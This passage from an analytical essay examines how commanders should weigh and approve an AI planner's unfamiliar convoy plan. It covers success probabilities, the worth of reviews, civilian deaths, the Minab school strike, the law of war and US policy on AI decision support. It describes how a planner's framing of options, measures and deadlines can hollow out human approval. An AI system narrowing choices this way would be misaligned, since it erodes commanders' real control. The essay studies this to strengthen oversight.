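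| Northern road | 210 km at night, with fuel trucks. Half the escort feints at the bridge. Chance of success about 76%, and possibly as low as 63% or as high as 84%. It is 40% if the enemy finds the best reply. |
| Deciding assumption | The enemy's reserves stay at the bridge until the tenth hour. In exercises, reserves stayed in 9 of 12 cases. We don't know how this enemy commander responds to feints. |
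| What would prove it false | The reserves drive away from the bridge. A drone will watch them all night. Until the seventh hour, the convoy can turn back and reach the depot before dawn. |
| Remaining danger | From the seventh hour to the tenth, the reserves can still catch the convoy, and turning back would mean driving in daylight. |
| Other costs | Half the escort may suffer losses at the bridge. Enemy shellfire there could hit nearby houses. |
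| Objection | "The feint must look real for ten hours. In our wargame, the officer playing the enemy began to suspect it in the sixth." |
| Source and checks | The staff proposed the direct road and an AI planner the northern one. An engineer has checked the northern road for loaded trucks. Both roads' figures come from simulation. |
| Recommendation | The northern road, if the drone can fly. If it can't, the direct road. |

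The brief never gives 88% on its own, because that figure applies only if the reserves stay. It also makes the recommendation conditional on having the drone. Without it, the staff could not learn that its main assumption had failed, and the convoy would have no reason to turn back in time. The percentages don't account for the option of turning back, so the northern road is probably somewhat safer than they suggest.

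The recommendation comes last here because a commander who reads it first could anchor on it before reaching the objection. This is an inference from civilian experiments on anchoring. Officers usually learn to put the recommendation first so that a busy commander can't miss it, and a commander with only two minutes may reasonably prefer that order. Even then, the deciding assumption should come in the sentence right after the recommendation.

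A headquarters can find out whether such a brief works by testing it in peacetime. It could give officers a set of unfamiliar plans, plant serious flaws in half of them, and compare two formats. Suppose officers who read a short summary with one success figure accept 80% of the good plans and 50% of the bad ones, while officers who read the longer brief accept 70% and 20%. The summary gets more good plans accepted, so its readers may seem more open to new ideas. But if a bad plan costs three times what a good one gains, the average result per plan is

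$$0.5 \times 0.8\,G - 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 3G = -0.35\,G$$

with the summary and

$$0.5 \times 0.7\,G - 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 3G = +0.05\,G$$

with the longer brief. The headquarters would do better to reject every strange plan than to rely on the summary.

The planted flaws would also be useful training. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Officers whose planner has been right for months therefore most need practice, during exercises, at catching its mistakes.

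## Deciding whether to approve, and who answers for the decision

The commander can approve or reject the northern plan, but there are also useful answers in between.

| Answer | What it means for the convoy | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The trucks take the northern road at dusk | The reserves leave the bridge |
| Reject | The trucks take the direct road | The staff throws away a better plan |
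| Amend | For example, the northern road with the whole escort beside the trucks | The change removes what made the plan work |
| Delay | The staff runs another check first | Dusk passes |
| Commit in stages | The trucks go north but can turn back until the seventh hour | The enemy learns that a convoy is coming |

Commanders often amend plans, but amending an unfamiliar one is riskier. An officer who dislikes splitting the escort might accept the road and cancel the feint as a prudent compromise. The planner gives that version only a 64% chance of success, lower than either original plan. The staff therefore has to repeat all the checks on each amended version.

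The trucks must leave within an hour of dusk because the march takes 14 of the night's 15 hours. If they leave later, they will have to hide through a day, and if they wait for the next dusk, they will miss the 36-hour deadline. A commander who asks for a check that ends two hours after dusk has therefore rejected the plan the staff tested, perhaps without meaning to.

### Working out the convoy decision

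The northern road succeeds 88% of the time if the reserves stay at the bridge and 40% if they leave. The direct road succeeds 70% of the time, so the northern road is the better choice only if the reserves are more than 62.5% likely to stay.

The staff's 12 exercises put that chance at 75%, which is why it recommended the northern road. A headquarters without such a record might know only that the plan was strange and had passed one review, which in the earlier example made it 43% likely to be good. If "good" here means that the reserves stay, the northern road's chance of success is

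$$0.43 \times 88\% + 0.57 \times 40\% \approx 61\%,$$

and the commander should keep to the direct road.

A second, independent review could change that. If the plan passed, it would be 69% likely to be good, and the northern road's chance would rise to 73.2%, or 3.2 points above the direct road. But the plan would pass only about 56% of the time. Otherwise the trucks would take the direct road as before. On average, the second review therefore adds

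$$0.56 \times 3.2 \approx 1.8 \text{ percentage points}.$$

If each hour of waiting lowers the chance on both roads by one point, a two-hour review costs slightly more than it is worth.

The 1.8 points also depend on the second reviewer making its mistakes independently. With the correlations researchers have measured between language models, passing a second review raises the 43% only to 56% or 59%. Both are below 62.5%, so the commander would choose the direct road whatever the reviewer found.

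A check is worth its time only if some result would change the decision. At 43%, only a favourable result could change it. The commander with the exercise record starts at 75%, so only an unfavourable result could change that decision, and the same independent review would add 3.9 points. Even a spy who knew exactly what the reserves would do would add less than eight points in either case. No reviewer could know that much because, as CSET points out, nobody can fully remove uncertainty about questions such as what the enemy will do.

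Committing in stages lowers the threshold. Suppose that when the reserves leave, they do so before the seventh hour half the time. Suppose also that the drone sees these early departures, and that a second attempt by the direct road then succeeds 60% of the time. The northern plan's chance of success when the reserves leave rises from 40% to 50%, and the commander needs to be only about 53% sure that they will stay. That would change the answer for a commander who is 55% or 60% sure, but not for one who is 43% sure.

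The commander should decide in advance what would make the trucks turn back, such as ten vehicles leaving the bridge. Once the convoy is 105 km out and a hungry garrison is waiting, tired staff can easily persuade themselves that the ten vehicles are a routine relief.

### What a chance of success leaves out

These calculations consider only whether the convoy gets through. A commander also has to consider who will die, and which plan is better can depend on whose deaths the staff counts. In an invented example, the convoy gets through 76% of the time on the northern road and 70% on the direct road. A failed march kills 60 people on the northern road, where help is far away, and 20 on the direct road. If the convoy fails on either road, 200 people in the garrison also die. The northern plan's feint kills ten more people around the bridge than the direct plan would, counting residents and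 soldiers on both sides.

| Who is counted | Expected deaths, northern road | Expected deaths, direct road |
|---|---|---|
| Troops with the trucks | 14.4 | 6 |
| Those troops and the garrison | 62.4 | 66 |
| Those troops, the garrison and people around the bridge | 72.4 | 66 |

The better road changes twice as more groups of people are included in the count of expected deaths. No calculation can settle how much weight to give enemy soldiers' deaths, or whether residents' deaths should count for more than those of troops who accepted the risk. A planner that minimises expected deaths still has answers to both questions built in, and the commander should know what they are.

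The worst case may matter more than the average. If the enemy finds the best reply, the direct road still succeeds 55% of the time and the northern road only 40%. A commander might accept the northern road's greater risk for its better average if the army could survive losing the garrison, but might not if that loss would decide the war.

The percentages also don't account for the risk of escalation. The enemy's leaders might mistake the feint for the start of an offensive and respond with missiles somewhere else. The convoy's commander may not have the authority to take that risk, in which case a higher headquarters would have to decide before dusk.

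### How a commander can lose control while still approving

Suppose the commander sees only the planner's screen. It lists the northern road first, at 88%, then two clumsy variants of it at 61% and 55%. A clock shows 20 minutes until the trucks must leave. The commander studies all three plans carefully and approves the first.

A person made that decision, but the system set the options, their order, the measure of success and the deadline. The direct road wasn't among the options. The percentages were based on trucks and left out deaths. The 20-minute deadline may have come from a small penalty in the planner's score for each minute of delay, when the real limit was an hour after dusk. The commander need not have had automation bias, because the chosen plan was the best of the three on the screen.

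Marijan argues in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that AI affects which information comes first, which options look credible and how long people have to think, so human judgement can become mere procedure even when a person formally authorises each strike. The article is an opinion piece and contains no measurements. Human staffs also choose what a commander sees, and some have always padded briefings with options they expected the commander to reject. But a commander can ask the operations officer what the staff left out, and a human staff cannot produce a new set of options every minute.

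Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that speed can also weaken restraint without anyone breaking the law. The law permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and armies have often left lawful targets alone, partly because they could not find or strike them all. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 targets a year with a system that generates 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. An officer could review each one properly and still take part in far more destruction than anyone had decided on. Shereshevsky presents this as theory, and it is an open question whether armies in bitter wars would destroy much less without such systems.

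To judge the quality of the reviews, an outsider would need to know how many people reviewed the targets, for how long, and how often they said no. An outsider can't tell from the number of strikes alone whether reviewers had time to think. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, or one every 86 seconds. But seven officers working round the clock and splitting the targets between them could have spent ten minutes on each, and planners may have prepared many of the targets long before the war.

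Congress heard similar concerns on 16 September 2026. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including people from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. It names decision-support systems among the technologies that raise concerns about the loss of meaningful human control. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses said human approval may not be enough as AI recommends more targets and leaves people less time to intervene. The warning is serious, but it is expert opinion, not evidence of what happened in a particular headquarters.

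A commander can regain some control before the planner runs by stating the measure of success, the real deadline and at least one option that must appear on the list. Asking for the best plan under a second measure, such as fewest deaths, takes the planner seconds and would probably have made it display the direct road. CSET also recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use such a system, and adjust its settings as conditions change.

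### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran campaign, a missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. Counts of the dead range from more than 150 to more than 170, and most were pupils.

The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The school building had once belonged to the adjacent Iranian base, which US forces were attacking. Officers at US Central Command worked out the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post (2026) also reported, from its own sources, that the target list probably contained an intelligence error. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources. In July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not formally released the findings or directly accepted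 blame.

The evidence that AI played a part is weaker. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven system to identify top-priority targets in the campaign and help choose weapons. So the school could have passed through Maven, but this doesn't show that an algorithm selected it or ranked it highly. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and other sources blamed people. Marijan also thinks the likely cause was outdated intelligence, not AI itself.

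A later report complicates both explanations. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to verify old intelligence again. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's own target-development platform. If this is right, people ignored a problem the software had flagged, which would be the opposite of automation bias, and requiring a human to approve every strike would not have saved the children.

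People dispute whether the pace that AI made possible led officers to skip the check, and nobody has shown publicly that it did. Old data has caused such mistakes without AI. In 1999, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after relying, by its own account, on outdated maps and databases. But if officers had ten times as many targets to verify and no more people to do it, AI could have contributed to the mistake without recommending the school.

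In May the Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), told Congress that the Iran campaign was proving the power of AI-enabled warfighting, and that the question was now how to scale it, not whether it works. The number of targets struck does not by itself show how well the system works. Congress would also need to know how many of the targets were wrong and how many of those mistakes reviewers caught.

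### Precautions, and mistakes made in good faith

Article 57 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that keep harm to civilians as low as feasible, and call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

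In the convoy plan, these duties apply mainly to the feint, because firing at enemy positions near a bridge is an attack, unlike driving trucks along a road. The staff has to know who lives in the houses nearby, and whether the feint would work as well at a time when fewer people are at home or from a position farther away.

Courts judge a commander on what he knew at the time, a principle that lawyers often trace to the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general. In 1944 he ordered the destruction of much of northern Norway because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him, but they did not come in the way he feared. A US tribunal at Nuremberg thought he might have been wrong about the need for the destruction. It acquitted him on that charge because the danger had honestly seemed urgent to him, though it convicted him of other crimes. A commander who sent the convoy north after proper checks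 would have a similar defence if the reserves left the bridge.

The defence is weaker for someone who could easily have known more. Several states describe the standard as information reasonably available at the time, which includes a report that an officer could have requested but didn't. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence at Minab shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Old data doesn't prove this by itself, because officers may have had no practical way to learn that it was old. The argument is much stronger if officials ignored repeated warnings to check the data.

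A breach of the duty to take precautions is not automatically a war crime. Convicting an individual generally requires proof of intent or, on some views, recklessness. A state can therefore be responsible for an unlawful strike even if no court would convict any individual officer. This outcome is more likely when the decision is spread among analysts, software and commanders.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes this body of law, holds that the law's duties fall on people and that AI should support their judgement and not replace it. Since 2021 it has also called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ban would not apply to the convoy's planner, which is not a weapon, but the wording is still a useful standard because it concerns effects. Officers can often predict a plan's effects, such as where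 the shells will land, without knowing how the planner arrived at the plan.

### Whether US rules reach planning software

The main US policy on military autonomy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. A targeting aid built into a weapon may fall under it, but a program that only writes convoy plans seems to fall outside it.

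Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House committee's draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force, and it explicitly includes operational planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". Retired Air Force Lieutenant General Bill Bender supported oversight but worried that Congress would be slow to loosen the limits as the technology improved.

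Even for weapons, the directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. An officer might meet that test by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, without approving each shot. A Pentagon official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop, but that may overstate what it requires.

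On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. These requirements do not include being able to explain an output, so a well-tested planner could meet the standard even if nobody knew why it chose the northern road.

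The memorandum also makes commanders accountable, but that passage concerns censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and privacy, and doesn't specify who answers for a bad war plan. Ordinary military law partly fills this gap, because it already makes commanders responsible for their orders. The Pentagon official likewise told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

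Critics worry more about whether those people will have the means to exercise that responsibility. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask about safeguards if the update shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use human judgement. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update and later on the West Point experiment with cadets, was less concerned. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, though he would like Congress to write human decision-making on the use of force into law.

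A Senate committee's draft of the defence bill, approved in June, goes further than the House version. Liang reports that it would require covered systems to allow supervision and intervention, and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a repository of incident reports, including near misses. NOTUS points out that it doesn't define what human judgement would look like in practice. The records might be the most useful part for the convoy's commander, but rules that covered only target selection would leave out the choice of road and the decision to split the escort.

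### Ordering a plan without knowing why it should work

The case for approving a plan nobody can explain begins with how commanders already work. They act on weather forecasts they could not produce or check, and on an engineer's word that a bridge will hold. In such cases, they need evidence that the source is usually right. Experienced officers also make good decisions they struggle to explain, and no law forbids acting on intuition. If an AI planner had a long record of good but strange plans, rejecting the next one because nobody could explain it would sacrifice lives to preserve a feeling of control.

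On this view, the law is no obstacle either. It concerns what an attack will hit, how much harm to expect and what precautions are feasible, all of which the staff can work out from the plan itself. A lawyer reviewing the feint needs the firing positions and a map of the houses, but does not need an explanation of the neural network.

Opponents reply that an AI planner differs from a human expert. An officer who doubts an engineer can ask whether she has seen the bridge, and the engineer knows that she may lose her career or her life if she is careless. She has also learned from the same physical world as the commander, so other people can usually imagine the mistakes she might make. Clark adds that many people with different expertise work on a conventional plan, and their disagreements act as checks and balances, while it is almost impossible to understand how an AI reaches a decision.

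The comparison with intuition also has limits. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that expert intuition deserves trust only where the environment is regular and the expert has had enough chances to learn from feedback. A weather forecaster gets feedback every day, but neither an officer nor a planner gets it on relief convoys against this enemy, which is a reason to distrust both.

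Sherman's obedience to Grant at Vicksburg is also a poor model for a commander following an AI planner. Grant, as the superior officer, was accountable for the plan, but an AI cannot be held accountable, however capable it is.

A stronger legal objection concerns proportionality, the weighing of civilian harm against military advantage. The feint captures no ground and may destroy very little. Its whole advantage is that it keeps the reserves away from the trucks. A commander who doesn't know that has nothing to weigh against harm to the houses near the bridge, and so cannot make the judgement the law requires.

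This objection seems right, but meeting it doesn't require a full explanation. The commander must know what each attack in the plan is for and have some reason to believe it will achieve that. The commander doesn't need to know why the planner chose a feint over a smokescreen, or which calculations led it to choose a particular bridge. So a plan that nobody can explain may be lawful if it only moves supplies, but very hard to justify if it includes an attack whose purpose nobody can state.

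Whether the order is responsible as well as lawful also depends on whether the commander knows why the plan should work. Without that knowledge, neither the commander nor the subordinates who have to improvise when the radio fails can tell when the plan has stopped working. This matters a great deal for a plan that commits everything at once, and less for one with a strong record, a clear warning sign and a way to reverse course. The convoy's commander is in a fairly good position because the plan has one known assumption, a drone can monitor that assumption, and there are seven hours in which to turn round.

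### Who answers if the convoy is lost

The commander answers for the order, but an inquiry that examined only the commander's decision would miss some of the likelier faults. A staff officer may have reported the road as checked when the engineer had seen only half of it. An official may have approved the AI planner for use without testing it on night marches. A more senior general may have demanded a decision in ten minutes when there was time for an hour. An army that blames only the last person to approve the plan has little reason to correct these other faults. The Pentagon's phrase "chain of command" is broad enough to cover everyone involved.

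To find out who was at fault, an inquiry would need records from well before the approval. Marijan wants states to document decisions by operators, commanders and legal advisers throughout a system's life, in a form that outsiders can review. CSET proposes that each unit have an officer who records flaws in the system and mistakes by its users, as units already do for accidents.

A two-page record might be enough for the convoy. It would give the planner's version, the reports it used and their dates, the 12 exercises behind the 75%, the objection about the sixth hour, and how long the commander had to decide. It should also include the commander's reason for choosing the road, in the commander's own words. A commander who can write only that the planner recommended it should reconsider before the trucks leave, because that is not a reason. The staff should finish the record before dusk,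 because by morning everyone will know what the reserves did and few people will accurately remember how sure they had been.
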